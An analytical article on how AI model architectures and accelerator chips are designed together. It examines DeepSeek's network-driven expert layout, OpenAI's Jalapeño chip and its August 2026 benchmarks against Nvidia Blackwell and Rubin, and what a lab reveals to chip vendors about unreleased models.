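DeepSeek divides its users into two groups, so that the GPUs can compute for one group while the other group's tokens are being sent between them. Each layer then takes at least as long as two transfers, or 242 microseconds. With 61 layers, a token takes 14.8 milliseconds, so no user can get more than 67 tokens per second, however fast the GPUs are. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system links 72 GPUs at 900 gigabytes per second each, which cuts the transfer time to 6.7 microseconds and raises the limit to about 1,200 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues stress that this figure is theoretical. It leaves out the fixed delay of each message, which matters more as transfers get shorter.

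DeepSeek restricted which experts its model can use together to suit the network between Nvidia's H800 GPUs, which it couldn't change. GPUs in the same server can exchange data about four times as fast as GPUs in different servers, at roughly 160 gigabytes per second against 40. DeepSeek put its 256 experts into eight groups of 32, one group per server, and trained the model to send each token to experts in at most four groups. A token crosses the slower network once for each server it is sent to, and the faster links inside that server then carry it to the right experts. In the worst case, this reduces the number of slow crossings per token from eight to four.

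TPUs instead favour fewer, wider experts. According to MaxText's guide, if a lab spreads experts over a ring of four Ironwood TPUs during training, each expert must be at least about 13,000 wide, or the links between the chips will limit training speed. The experts of gpt-oss-120b are about 2,880 wide, and DeepSeek-V3's size implies experts roughly 2,000 wide. Both models have many narrow experts, whereas the large TPU models in the guide have 16 or 64 wide ones.

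### Number formats

A model's number format affects all of these calculations. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the bytes per weight and, on chips with suitable circuits, doubles the arithmetic rate. The batch needed for balance stays about the same, but everything runs twice as fast. If the chip can store 8-bit weights but must still calculate in 16 bits, the batch needed halves but the peak rate stays the same.

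The lab has to prepare the model for the number format it will run in. OpenAI trained gpt-oss in the final stages with its expert weights in MXFP4, a format in which small blocks of four-bit numbers share a scaling factor. This format lets the larger gpt-oss model fit on a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, but Hopper's matrix units keep only 13 fraction bits when adding up products, which can make training unstable. DeepSeek limited the errors by giving each small block of numbers its own scaling factor. In tests on two smaller models, this kept the loss of accuracy below 0.25% compared with 16-bit training. But Hopper can't apply the scaling factors inside its matrix units, so partial results must move to other parts of the chip and back. DeepSeek also invented a logarithmic format to shrink the data its experts exchange. The format worked well in experiments,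 but DeepSeek dropped it because converting to and from it on Hopper could have added 50 to 100% overhead to communication.

Zhao and colleagues ask chipmakers for more precise addition and for matrix units that apply scaling factors themselves. They want separate circuits for communication, which occupied up to 20 of the H800's processor cores during training. They also suggest a single network within and between servers, hardware that compresses data on its way through the network, and memory stacked directly on the processor. The paper acknowledges that Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper, already handles scaling factors in hardware. A lab that buys its chips can therefore get what it needs, but it may have to design its model around the problem first and wait for the next generation of chips.

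### Do OpenAI and Anthropic need different chips?

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis claims much stronger dependencies. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, he said that DeepSeek shaped V3's experts for Hopper and V4's for Blackwell and Huawei's chips, and that TPUs are excellent chips but run DeepSeek's models badly. He also said that OpenAI's models are much sparser than Anthropic's. Given where he saw the labs' designs heading, he said TPUs could be a terrible choice for OpenAI, and GPUs could be a terrible choice for training Anthropic's or Google's models.

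Patel, an analyst, gave no measurements for these claims, and SemiAnalysis was still adding TPUs to its public benchmark at the time. His claim about DeepSeek is plausible from the arithmetic, though padding, the obvious explanation, accounts for little of it. DeepSeek-V3 is 7,168 numbers wide, exactly 28 times 256, so that width needs no padding on a 256-wide unit. Its compressed attention vector fits less well. The cache size implies 576 numbers per layer, which fill 75% of the 768 columns that the unit has to process. The model's many narrow experts probably cause more trouble, because of the traffic between chips. Google publishes tuned settings for running DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss on Ironwood, so "bad" can't mean that TPUs are unusable for such models.

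Outsiders can check even less of what Patel says about OpenAI and Anthropic, since neither company publishes the architecture of its main models. OpenAI's one relevant disclosure, that gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion weights (4.4%) for each token, fits his description. Anthropic has released nothing comparable. If Patel is right, OpenAI needs larger batches and faster links among many chips, while Anthropic can keep its chips busy with fewer users. But Patel also says that Anthropic trains mainly on TPUs and serves Claude largely on Amazon's Trainium chips and on GPUs. If so, a model can run well enough on several kinds of chip to be worth selling, even if its architecture suits one of them best.

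### Does joint design multiply the gains?

Patel's boldest claim concerns the size of the prize. If a lab can double performance in the model, in the software and in the chip, one would expect an eightfold gain overall. Patel said that optimising all three together makes it a hundredfold. For that to happen, the combination would have to be worth 12.5 times as much as its parts:

interaction = joint gain / (model gain × software gain × chip gain) = 100 / (2 × 2 × 2) = 12.5

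An interaction above 1 can occur when one change is useless without another. A new attention method may be slow until someone writes a kernel for it, and the kernel may be slow until a chip has enough fast memory to hold its data. An interaction below 1 can also occur, because two changes may save the same memory traffic, or the first may remove the bottleneck that the second was meant to reduce.

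Most published studies vary only the model or only the chip, so they can't show how each shapes the other. *Exstill* (2026) notes that studies of hardware-aware model design keep the chip fixed and change only the model. One of them, *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026), chose a model's shape for a small Nvidia board and compared it with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which runs at about the same speed. After identical training, the new shape had 19% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Both models were small and predicted text poorly, so this gain from fitting a model to a chip may not carry over to large models.

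Ding and Shang (2026), in *Learning to Formulate*, come closer to a proper test. They simulated a small configurable GPU running Qwen2.5-0.5B and let a program optimise the software, the chip or both, with the same limit on chip area in each case. The table below gives processing times as a share of the original design's, so lower is better. The last two columns are calculated from their results.

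| Phase | Software only | Chip only | Both together | Product of the separate results | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 0.758 | 0.440 | 0.377 | 0.334 | 0.88 |
| Decode | 0.934 | 0.454 | 0.428 | 0.424 | 0.99 |

Joint design gave the best result in both prefill and decode, but its gain was no larger than the product of the separate gains from software and chip changes, and in prefill it was smaller. Ding and Shang emphasise that joint design is 2.2 times as fast as software changes alone, but nearly all of that speedup comes from the better chip. In decode, joint design was only 6% faster than optimising the chip alone.

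Another of their experiments found a real interaction between the chip and its kernels. The program could add registers, the fastest storage on the chip, and choose among kernels that needed different numbers of them. Adding registers did nothing for the old kernels, and the better kernels didn't fit on the chip without the extra registers. Changing both made prefill almost 2.8 times as fast. But in this simplified model, extra registers could never speed up an existing kernel, so changing the chip alone was bound to fail.

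Simulated gains also need checking. In one of Ding and Shang's tests, the simplified cost model predicted that the chosen designs would take a third of the original time, but detailed simulation showed they would take 79 to 90% of it. The study also covers only two of Patel's three layers, because the AI model never changed.

The compression of DeepSeek's cache suggests that savings from separate changes to a model don't always multiply. *Double KV Cache Optimization on Apple Silicon* lists three techniques in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash that shrink the cache by factors of about 4, 1.5 and 2, apart from the switch to four-bit numbers. Multiplied together, these would shrink it about 12-fold, but it shrinks only about fourfold beyond what four-bit numbers achieve. The techniques may overlap, or may not all apply to the same part of the cache.

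Gains can be very large when a model and a chip fit badly to begin with. DeepSeek's faster network raised the theoretical speed limit 18-fold, and the divided matrix unit ran small batches more than 8 times as fast. Patel cites a roughly 30-fold improvement on DeepSeek's models between Hopper and Blackwell, each at its best settings, but that figure combines new chips, faster links and better software, which he says are hard to separate. A hundredfold improvement over a bad match, or over several years of progress on every front, is believable. It wouldn't show that three twofold gains had combined into a hundredfold one, and none of the measurements here comes near the interaction of 12.5 which that would require.

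A convincing test would compare all eight combinations of two versions of the model, two of the software and two of the chip. The two models would have to be equally good, and every combination would need the same limits on power, chip area and response time. The original design would also have to be strong. Software that Ding and Shang tuned for an existing Nvidia chip ran Qwen3-8B's layers only 7.5% faster than SGLang, a widely used serving system, so even a twofold gain from software alone is a lot to expect against a good competitor.

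No lab would manufacture an extra chip for such an experiment, but a lab could simulate one. OpenAI has a simulator for Jalapeño that Shan and colleagues describe as accurate to within 5% of the real hardware. The benchmark results OpenAI has shared compare finished chips on open models, so they can't separate the benefit of designing the model and chip together from the benefit of having a good chip.

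## What did OpenAI gain by designing Jalapeño itself?

Jalapeño beats Nvidia's Blackwell generation by a wide margin and roughly matches Vera Rubin, Blackwell's successor, which began shipping in 2026. A company's first chip rarely performs this well. But OpenAI has published figures only for open models, two of them from other companies, so its knowledge of its own unreleased models can explain little of the measured lead. Newer memory, a fresh design, and software that OpenAI's models helped write explain more of it.

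### Short paths to memory

In theory, Jalapeño should be even faster than it is. A rack of 128 chips can read more than a petabyte per second from memory, and a model with a trillion four-bit weights takes up about half a terabyte. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* calculates that the rack could read the model more than 2,000 times per second, which would give a single user about 2,000 tokens per second. OpenAI concedes that a real system falls well short of that speed. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on OpenAI's talk at the chip-design conference Hot Chips, the company attributes the gap to delays inside the chip, where data travels long routes and cores compete for a shared memory system and often have to wait for one another.

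Even short delays matter. DeepSeek R1, one of the models OpenAI tested, has 61 layers. At 700 tokens per second, the chips have 1.43 milliseconds for each token, or about 23 microseconds per layer. Three waits of 2 microseconds in each layer would take a quarter of that time.

On a GPU, any core can reach any part of the memory, but its requests pass through a complicated shared system that delays them. GPUs hide the delay by giving each core other work while it waits, but a small batch doesn't provide enough. OpenAI instead divided Jalapeño into 64 slices. Each slice has its own cores and its own share of the chip's HBM4, about 3.4 gigabytes, which those cores can read at 240 gigabytes per second over a short path.

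The software has to put the right data in each slice. If a weight matrix has 8,192 columns, the software can store 128 of them in each slice. Every slice then multiplies the token's numbers by its own columns without reading any other slice's memory. The software can divide the KV cache in a similar way.

The slices still have to combine their results before the next step. Jalapeño has a separate network for this, which handles only the common patterns of exchange between cores, such as adding up partial sums. All other traffic, including data for other chips, goes over a general network. These exchanges between slices happen at predictable times, so the software can schedule arithmetic to run during them. Shan and colleagues think this simpler layout saves a lot of power compared with Nvidia's and Google's chips.

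Jalapeño's cores have a cache that the hardware fills by itself, whereas in most accelerators software copies each block of data into a core's local memory before the core needs it. The cores can also run later instructions while an earlier one waits for data. This design removes some fixed delays, but only if the hardware fetches the data early enough. Shan and colleagues warn that this timing is hard to predict. According to the chip analysis firm TechInsights, OpenAI uses its coding agent Codex to find a good fetching pattern for each matrix shape.

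### Small matrices and four-bit numbers

Jalapeño multiplies matrices much as a TPU does, in a grid that holds the weights in place while the tokens' numbers pass through. But it supports smaller matrices, which reduces padding. Shan and colleagues contrast this with the large grids in TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and chips from the start-up Etched. OpenAI could have fitted a large grid to its models if it had been certain of their dimensions, but supporting smaller matrices makes more sense for a company that expects those dimensions to change.

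OpenAI evidently expects to serve its models in four-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware gives Jalapeño's peak rate on eight-bit numbers as 3.4 quadrillion operations per second, a quarter of its four-bit rate. On many chips the eight-bit rate is half the four-bit rate, so a model that needed eight-bit arithmetic would lose much of Jalapeño's advantage. The chip's design revealed little about OpenAI's choice of format, because the company had already released gpt-oss in the same one.

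### One pool of chips and a large network

Many operators run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips because the two phases place different demands on a chip. OpenAI runs both on the same Jalapeño chips, mainly because traffic changes. Suppose an operator assigns 60 of 100 chips to prefill and 40 to decode, but users then start asking for longer answers and the ideal split becomes 40 and 60. The 40 decode chips can handle only two-thirds of the traffic that 100 chips could serve if each could run either phase, and about 33 of the prefill chips sit idle. Shan and colleagues say the mix of input, cached and output tokens has already changed a lot as models moved from answering questions to reasoning and then to working as agents.

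Separate groups also have to pass each request's KV cache from one to the other, which is usually a smaller problem. DeepSeek-V3's cache for an 8,000-token prompt takes up about 560 megabytes, which a 200-gigabyte-per-second link can transfer in about 3 milliseconds. The transfer takes longer for very long contexts, or for models that compress their caches less.

The drawback of using a single pool of chips for both phases is that every chip carries circuits that one phase or the other hardly uses. Jalapeño switches off the circuits it doesn't need, whereas a whole idle chip would keep drawing power for its memory and network links. Shan and colleagues say that separate groups of chips for each phase can still be better when demand is large, steady and predictable, and that Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs benefit a lot from this separation.

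Each of the 128 chips in a rack can exchange data with the others at 600 gigabytes per second. A second network connects up to 16 racks, or 2,048 chips, at 200 gigabytes per second per chip. OpenAI intends the faster links for matrices split across several chips, and the slower ones for spreading out experts. Zhao and colleagues' formula for DeepSeek-V3 gives an upper limit of about 810 tokens per second per user with the faster links and about 270 with the slower ones.

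None of the models in OpenAI's published tests needs 2,048 chips, but Shan and colleagues say the larger network leaves room for models of 10 to 20 trillion weights or contexts of 2 to 4 million tokens. They estimate that the links account for only about 10% of the system's cost. At four bits each, 20 trillion weights would take up 10 of the roughly 27 terabytes of memory in a rack.

### The August 2026 tests

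OpenAI published its first detailed results for Jalapeño on 25 August 2026. It used InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. It tested gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek R1 (670 billion weights) and Kimi K2.5 (a trillion weights), which comes from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. It compared Jalapeño with two of Nvidia's Blackwell systems, the GB200 for gpt-oss-120b and the GB300 for the other two models.

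To compare chips of different sizes, OpenAI divided throughput by each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Throughput counts both prompt and answer tokens. In the table, which uses OpenAI's figures, Jalapeño's result always comes first.

| | gpt-oss-120b (against GB200) | DeepSeek R1 (against GB300) | Kimi K2.5 (against GB300) |
|---|---|---|---|
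| Peak throughput, tokens per second per kilowatt | 85,448 / 44,960 (1.9×) | 19,641 / 11,781 (1.7×) | 18,195 / 11,862 (1.5×) |
| Shortest time for a whole request, seconds | 1.03 / 1.80 (1.7×) | 1.65 / 5.99 (3.6×) | 1.56 / 5.31 (3.4×) |
| Fastest output for one user, tokens per second | 1,459 / 535 (2.7×) | 700 / 169 (4.1×) | 694 / 182 (3.8×) |
| Throughput per kilowatt at the rival's fastest speed | 22,935 / 427 (54×) | 12,258 / 118 (104×) | 6,744 / 120 (56×) |

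Few operators would choose the setting that produces the very large ratios in the last row. To give a user 169 tokens per second on DeepSeek R1, the GB300 has to run with almost no batching, which cuts its throughput per kilowatt by 99%, from 11,781 tokens per second to 118. A request at that speed involves about 1,500 tokens per second, including the prompt. At 118 per kilowatt, this implies that one user occupies nearly 13 kilowatts of GPUs, or about nine GPUs.

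Jalapeño can reach 700 tokens per second per user, so at 169 it can still serve many users at once, and its throughput is 62% of its peak. The factor of 104 therefore mostly reflects how badly the GB300 performs at the edge of its range. A more useful comparison for an operator is between Jalapeño at 169 tokens per second per user and the GB300 at its most efficient setting, where each user gets a much slower answer. Jalapeño still processes slightly more per kilowatt, though not with the other two models.

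Rated chip power is also an imperfect measure. OpenAI says Jalapeño never drew more than 550 watts for long in these tests, so its rating understates its efficiency, though the GPUs may also have drawn less than their ratings. A data centre also has to power the host computers and network switches. Shan and colleagues estimate that 128 Jalapeño chips with their hosts draw about 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts per chip. When they compared systems by total electricity drawn from the utility, Jalapeño still beat Blackwell in almost every scenario.

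In that comparison, Blackwell used speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. In ServeTheHome's example, seven runs of the draft model and one of the main model produce up to eight tokens. OpenAI's main results don't use speculative decoding on either side. In an extra test on DeepSeek R1, only the GB300 used it, and Jalapeño's lead shrank to about 1.5 times in peak throughput per kilowatt and 2.2 times in latency.

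Shan and colleagues are enthusiastic about the chip but note limits in the evidence. All the figures come from OpenAI, though Shan and colleagues saw some runs in person and confirmed that the models did as well on a set of school mathematics problems as on Nvidia's chips. They didn't run the full benchmark suite. Nvidia and AMD have also published results for newer and larger models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, which are harder to get running on a new chip.

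The tests also contained only single questions and answers. SemiAnalysis's second benchmark, AgentX, uses long contexts and many turns, and also tests how well a system stores and reuses its caches between turns. Shan and colleagues hadn't seen Jalapeño's results on it. This is the most important gap, because OpenAI says it designed the chip especially for interactive agents.

### Against Vera Rubin

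Blackwell is also an easier comparison for Jalapeño because its memory is a generation older. Vera Rubin uses HBM4 and the same TSMC process as Jalapeño, and it taped out in October 2025, only a month before Jalapeño. Results that Nvidia published with the cloud company CoreWeave in July 2026 show a Rubin rack producing 5.4 times as much per megawatt as a GB200 rack. That figure isn't directly comparable to Jalapeño's lead of 1.5 to 1.9 times, because Nvidia used GB200 results from 2025, when its software was still new, while OpenAI compared Jalapeño with the best results of July 2026.

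Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt than Rubin and almost the same number per dollar, although only Rubin used speculative decoding. They say speculative decoding cuts the cost per token by a factor of 3 to 5, so they expect Jalapeño to become much cheaper to run once OpenAI adds it.

That factor may be too high for some workloads. In OpenAI's tests on DeepSeek R1, speculative decoding reduced Jalapeño's lead over the GB300 from 1.7 to 1.5 times in peak throughput, and from 3.6 to 2.2 times in latency. This implies that speculative decoding raised the GB300's peak throughput by only about a tenth and made its answers about 1.6 times as fast. Speculative decoding doesn't speed up prefill, which makes up much of the work in this test. It also needs spare arithmetic capacity, and a large batch leaves little. A factor of 3 to 5 is more plausible for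 small batches and long answers.

Rubin and Jalapeño were both immature when these results came out, and the figures for both came from engineering samples. A revised version of Jalapeño, already in production at the foundry in August, should deliver about 25% more performance per watt. OpenAI seems to have roughly matched Nvidia's newest generation and may have passed it in efficiency. Shan and colleagues think OpenAI got its software working sooner, not that Nvidia's hardware is worse.

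### How much of the lead depends on secret models?

The chip's specifications alone can account for its lead in peak throughput. Jalapeño's peak four-bit arithmetic rate is about 19 trillion operations per second for each rated watt, against about 11 trillion for the GB300. That ratio of 1.8 is close to the measured lead of 1.5 to 1.7 on DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. Prompts make up most of the tokens in the test and arithmetic limits prefill, so any competent chip with these specifications would be expected to have about the same lead. The specifications are partly OpenAI's achievement, because the company left out what only training needs, but a designer can do that without seeing an unreleased model.

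Memory bandwidth explains some of Jalapeño's lead in speed. Each chip can read 15.4 terabytes per second, about 1.9 times the GB300's 8. For a single user, though, Jalapeño was about 4 times as fast on the two larger models, so other factors, including the short paths to memory and the kernels, account for the remaining factor of about 2. This split is rough because the systems may have spread each request over different numbers of chips. OpenAI had recently gone from groups of 8 chips to groups of 32, which adds bandwidth.

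Shan and colleagues suggest that starting from scratch may also have helped OpenAI, because it had no older software to support. A chip start-up with no AI lab behind it can start from scratch too, but Nvidia can't easily do so.

Kernels may matter as much as any of this. Shan and colleagues saw throughput at some speeds more than double in less than two weeks on the same chips, a bigger gain than Jalapeño's whole lead over Blackwell in peak throughput. OpenAI's engineers start with a kernel that gives correct results, and an AI system then searches for faster versions. On selected attention and expert blocks of gpt-oss, the AI's versions ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those by human experts, though OpenAI stresses that this isn't the speedup for the whole model. Within two months, the team also used Codex to get three open models that weren't in its original plans running well.

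OpenAI can use Codex to write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs too, so not all of this is a benefit of designing its own chip. But it needed its own chip to choose hardware that suits this way of programming. OpenAI calls Jalapeño a clear and predictable target for human and AI programmers. However, the cores rely on early fetching, which is hard for people to reason about. OpenAI accepted that difficulty because an AI agent can try thousands of variants. Outsiders disagree about how mature the software is. Shan and colleagues consider it proven, while TechInsights still counts its immaturity as a weakness.

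Of the possible causes of Jalapeño's results, OpenAI's knowledge of its own secret models has the least evidence. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI says it co-designed none of the three test models with the chip. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI had no kernel for DeepSeek's compressed attention until it ran this benchmark, which suggests that its own models don't use that method. Jalapeño still did very well on it, which is good evidence for Shan and colleagues' view that it is a general inference chip. They credit the results to "extreme" co-design, by which they mean designing hardware and software together, something any skilled chip team with good kernel writers could attempt.

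If Jalapeño were especially suited to OpenAI's style of model, gpt-oss should have benefited most. Among the models tested, the chip's lead on gpt-oss was the largest in peak throughput but the smallest in latency and single-user speed. Even this mixed result is weak evidence, because the gpt-oss comparison was against the GB200 rather than the GB300.

OpenAI says that Jalapeño's advantage widened further on its frontier models in internal tests, but it gives no figures. It suggests that the architecture becomes more valuable as workloads grow. Its public results don't support this explanation well. OpenAI compared Jalapeño with the GB300 on DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, and all of Jalapeño's ratios were lower on Kimi, the larger model.

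If the lead is greater on OpenAI's frontier models, a good fit between those models and the chip is a natural explanation. But OpenAI may also have spent more time tuning Jalapeño's kernels for its own models, or less time tuning the GPU versions. OpenAI could help distinguish these explanations by publishing the same ratios for one frontier model, tuned equally carefully on both chips, without revealing the model's dimensions. If Jalapeño's lead were three times as large as on an open model of similar size, co-design with the model might explain much of it. If the lead were only 20% larger, secrecy and co-design would be poor reasons to build a chip.

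Private information may still have helped OpenAI make broad choices. It knows better than any vendor how ChatGPT and Codex traffic has changed, and those changes favour a single pool of chips. It also knows how large it wants its models to become, which may explain the network of 2,048 chips. But its traffic data shows how people use its models and doesn't reveal how the models work.

### Nine months or sixteen?

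The speed of the project is a separate gain. OpenAI counts nine months to the tape-out in November 2025. ServeTheHome reports that this count began with the first RTL code, which would have been in about February 2025, and that OpenAI had an architecture concept in late 2024. Shan and colleagues count sixteen months to the same tape-out because they start with the first hiring, in the middle of 2024.

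OpenAI took about a year to get from concept to tape-out, which is very fast compared with the 18 to 24 months that Futurum Group gives for a fast project. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) similarly says that OpenAI halved the usual development time. Comparing nine months with 18 to 24 exaggerates the achievement, because the nine months exclude the time OpenAI spent working out the architecture. In its June announcement, OpenAI went further and claimed "design to production in nine months", although volume production will start only in 2027.

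AI did part of the design work. Before tape-out, engineers run slow design tools repeatedly, and after each run someone has to read the logs, work out what went wrong and change the settings. Futurum Group quotes Richard Ho saying his engineers start hundreds of AI agents to do this overnight. Ho also said this is much less straightforward than having an agent write ordinary software.

The agents also improved the circuits. OpenAI says AI assistance reduced the area of the matrix units by 10% and the area of the vector units, which do simpler arithmetic on lists of numbers, by 8%. The company used the freed space to add computing power. Shan and colleagues point out that OpenAI didn't state the exact operating conditions behind these figures. The savings are useful but much smaller than the chip's lead over Blackwell.

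The shorter schedule may matter more for co-design. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI made major changes up to the day it froze the RTL. Its designers could therefore use what researchers learned about models well into 2025, when a team on a two-year schedule would already have had to commit to a design.

It isn't clear how much AI sped up Jalapeño's development. Broadcom had spent a decade developing the packaging and networking that the chip needed, and Futurum Group doubts that a lab without such a partner could develop one as quickly. Futurum suggests watching whether OpenAI's second chip arrives faster than the first. The test is imperfect because a second design can reuse much of the first, but a slower second chip would be strong evidence against the idea that AI has permanently shortened chip development.

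### Deployment by December 2026

By early December 2026, OpenAI had not announced that Jalapeño was answering customers' requests. In August it had said it was still qualifying the chip for production and would begin deployment by the end of the year. The chips in its laboratory could already run OpenAI's models. Shan and colleagues saw a demonstration of Codex running on an internal model at 1.2 milliseconds per token, or about 830 tokens per second.

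Broadcom's Hock Tan told analysts on 2 September that the company had shipped Jalapeño, according to *Broadcom Is Building OpenAI's Secret Answer to Nvidia* (Sirois, 2026), a column by an investor who owns Broadcom shares. Tan also expected OpenAI to deploy more than 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor in 2028. But the shipped chips may be samples, and OpenAI can't use even production chips until they are installed in a working data centre.

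Any deployment in 2026 is likely to be small. Shan and colleagues reported in August that OpenAI would be collecting reliability data with its data-centre partners through January, and that its next goal after the first production use was 100 megawatts. At 160 kilowatts for each group of 128 chips and their hosts, 100 megawatts would power about 80,000 chips. That is 1% of the 10 gigawatts in OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom.

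Broadcom isn't sure how quickly its customers can put such chips to work. Millward (2026) reports in *Broadcom Q3 Results* that, on the same call, Tan partly attributed the company's cautious forecast to the availability of data-centre sites. Tan said Broadcom could ship significantly more chips, but wondered whether customers would deploy them "on a timely basis".

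## What must a chip designer know about an unreleased model?

A vendor that had never seen an OpenAI model could have made most of the design choices behind Jalapeño. But designers fitting a chip to one model would need facts that labs don't publish. The table lists these facts roughly in order of how much they reveal, from those that would hardly help a competitor to those that could save it months of experiments.

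| What the lab discloses | What the designer decides with it | What a competitor could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth targets | Number and speed of HBM stacks | Rough scale of the models |
| Mix of prompt and answer lengths | Balance between arithmetic and bandwidth | What customers use the models for, and what a request costs |
| Number formats | Circuits in the matrix unit | How far the lab can compress its models without harming them |
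| Matrix sizes | Tile size of the matrix unit | The model's width, a good clue to its total size |
| Attention method and KV cache per token | Memory per chip, and arithmetic relative to bandwidth | How the lab makes long contexts affordable |
| Number of experts, and how many each token uses | Network speed and number of linked chips | Sparsity, and so much of the cost of training and serving |
| Kernels and execution traces | Caches, data fetching and scheduling | Nearly the whole architecture, and the lab's own optimisations |
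| Research roadmap | What the chip should still run well years later | Which ideas worked in private experiments, and which the lab dropped |

Memory targets reveal little about a lab's models because many accelerators have a similar ratio of memory capacity to bandwidth. Reiner Pope, who worked on TPU architecture at Google and now runs the chip start-up MatX, explains this rule of thumb in a blackboard lecture, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*. A busy chip reads everything in its memory about once per decoding step, so a step takes roughly as long as capacity divided by bandwidth. Pope puts this at about 20 milliseconds for many generations of HBM. Jalapeño's roughly 215 gigabytes and 15.4 terabytes per second give 14 milliseconds. A lab that asks for a similar ratio tells a vendor only that it wants a large accelerator. If it asked for half the capacity at the same bandwidth, the vendor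 might guess that it planned smaller models or much faster answers.

The mix of prompts and answers is commercially sensitive, even though it doesn't reveal how a model works. If a competitor learned that nine-tenths of a lab's input was text stored from earlier turns, it could infer that long agent sessions had become most of the lab's business.

A designer may need to know several number formats for one model, because models often use fewer bits for multiplying weights than for attention. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, which estimates inference costs from outside the labs, therefore counts operations separately at each precision. If a lab also asked for four-bit arithmetic in attention, that would suggest the lab had found a way to do this without losing quality.

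Kernels are near the bottom of the table because their code has to match the model's dimensions. The documentation of DeepSeek's *FlashMLA*, a public library of attention kernels, gives the sizes of the keys and values (576 and 512 numbers in one mode), the format of the KV cache and the GPU generations that each kernel supports. In January 2026 developers noticed code in this library for an unknown "MODEL1", listed beside DeepSeek-V3.2. MODEL1 differed from V3.2 in cache layout, use of sparsity and eight-bit decoding, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly prepares new flagship AI model ahead of Lunar New Year* (2026). The developers took this as a sign of a new architecture. They expected DeepSeek to release V4 a few weeks later.

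DeepSeek publishes its models, so this leak probably did it little harm. A leak would hurt a closed lab more, especially if a competitor obtained an execution trace, a log of every operation the chip ran and how long it took. A trace shows the number of layers, the size of each multiplication and the traffic between experts. These are also the details a chip designer most wants. Richard Ho said in OpenAI's June announcement that the company had optimised Jalapeño around "the kernels, memory movement, networking, and serving patterns" of frontier models.

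### An invented example

Targets that look harmless on their own can give away facts from further down the table. Suppose a lab asks a vendor for a system that can give a single user 500 tokens per second, and says that this takes 10 terabytes per second of weight reads. The lab and its figures are invented, but the vendor's calculation would be simple:

10 TB/s / 500 tokens/s = 20 GB per token

A vendor building the arithmetic circuits will know which number format the lab intends to use, so it can calculate how many weights 20 gigabytes hold. The answer is 40 billion at four bits, or half a byte, per weight, and 20 billion at eight bits. This is the model's active parameter count, the number of weights it uses for each token.

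If speculative decoding produced an average of 2.5 tokens per pass through the model, the system would need only 200 passes per second and could read 50 gigabytes in each, which would allow up to 100 billion active parameters. The true number would probably be lower, because checking several tokens in one pass may require reading more experts than a single token uses.

Now suppose the lab also tells the vendor that it wants to serve a large batch of users at 50 tokens per second each, and that this takes 40 terabytes per second of weight reads. That is 800 gigabytes per step, or 1.6 trillion weights. In a large batch, almost every expert receives at least one token, so the system has to read nearly all the weights. This is why Pope's formula for memory time uses the total number of weights. The vendor can now work out the model's sparsity. The model uses 40 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights,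 or 2.5%, for each token.

A third target could reveal the size of the KV cache. If a context of a million tokens raises the single user's memory reads from 10 to 15 terabytes per second, the extra 5 terabytes per second come to 10 gigabytes for each new token, or 10 kilobytes of cache per token of context. This holds if the model reads its whole cache for each new token. With sparse attention it reads only part, so the cache would be larger.

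The lab could mislead the vendor by asking for 14 terabytes per second of bandwidth instead of 10. The vendor would then infer 56 billion active parameters instead of 40 billion, but the lab would pay for 40% more bandwidth than it needs.

### Telling a vendor less

Other ways of hiding a model from a chip vendor also have a price, usually a chip that fits the model less well.

A lab can give the vendor a stand-in workload, a made-up model with similar memory traffic but different dimensions. The vendor may then optimise for the wrong dimensions. If the real model is 2,880 wide, like gpt-oss, and the stand-in is 3,072 wide, a 256-wide matrix unit will be full when simulating the stand-in but only 94% full when running the real model. The lab could avoid this by using the real dimensions with random weights, but then only the weights stay secret. Random weights also don't route tokens to experts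 as trained ones do, so the simulated network traffic may be wrong, and the vendor can't use them to measure how often speculative decoding will guess correctly.

If a chip designer uses open models as proxies, the lab doesn't have to disclose anything. Open models are convenient for comparing finished chips, as OpenAI did with Jalapeño, but they are less reliable for designing one. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dylan Patel says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and other Chinese companies design their open models for GPUs. A vendor that tuned a new chip to those models would be designing it around decisions that suit Nvidia's hardware.

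Open models also differ too much to point to a single design. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash sends each token to 6 of 384 experts, plus one that every token uses, according to its deployment instructions. With four-bit weights, Jalapeño would need a batch of about 14,000 tokens (218 × 384 / 6) to keep its arithmetic units busy on those 384 experts, twice as many as for gpt-oss-120b. Attention varies too. Epoch AI notes that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 have three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention. The computation for linear attention grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash have replaced even those full-attention layers with sparse ones. The vendor would like to know which of these models most resembles the lab's own, but the lab would disclose information about its architecture by answering.

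A lab can compromise by giving a vendor ranges instead of exact numbers, but the amount of extra hardware this requires depends on what the ranges describe. Supporting a range of matrix sizes can take little extra hardware. The divisible matrix unit in *SISA* took up only 2.7% more area. A range for the KV cache can require much more. Suppose a lab said only that its future models would need between 1 and 70 kilobytes per token, which is about how far DeepSeek's cache shrank in two years. For 100 users with 128,000 tokens each, the caches would take up between 13 and 900 gigabytes. A vendor that planned for 900 might add several chips' worth of memory that the lab never used. The lab could narrow the range, but a narrow enough range would reveal about as much as the exact number.

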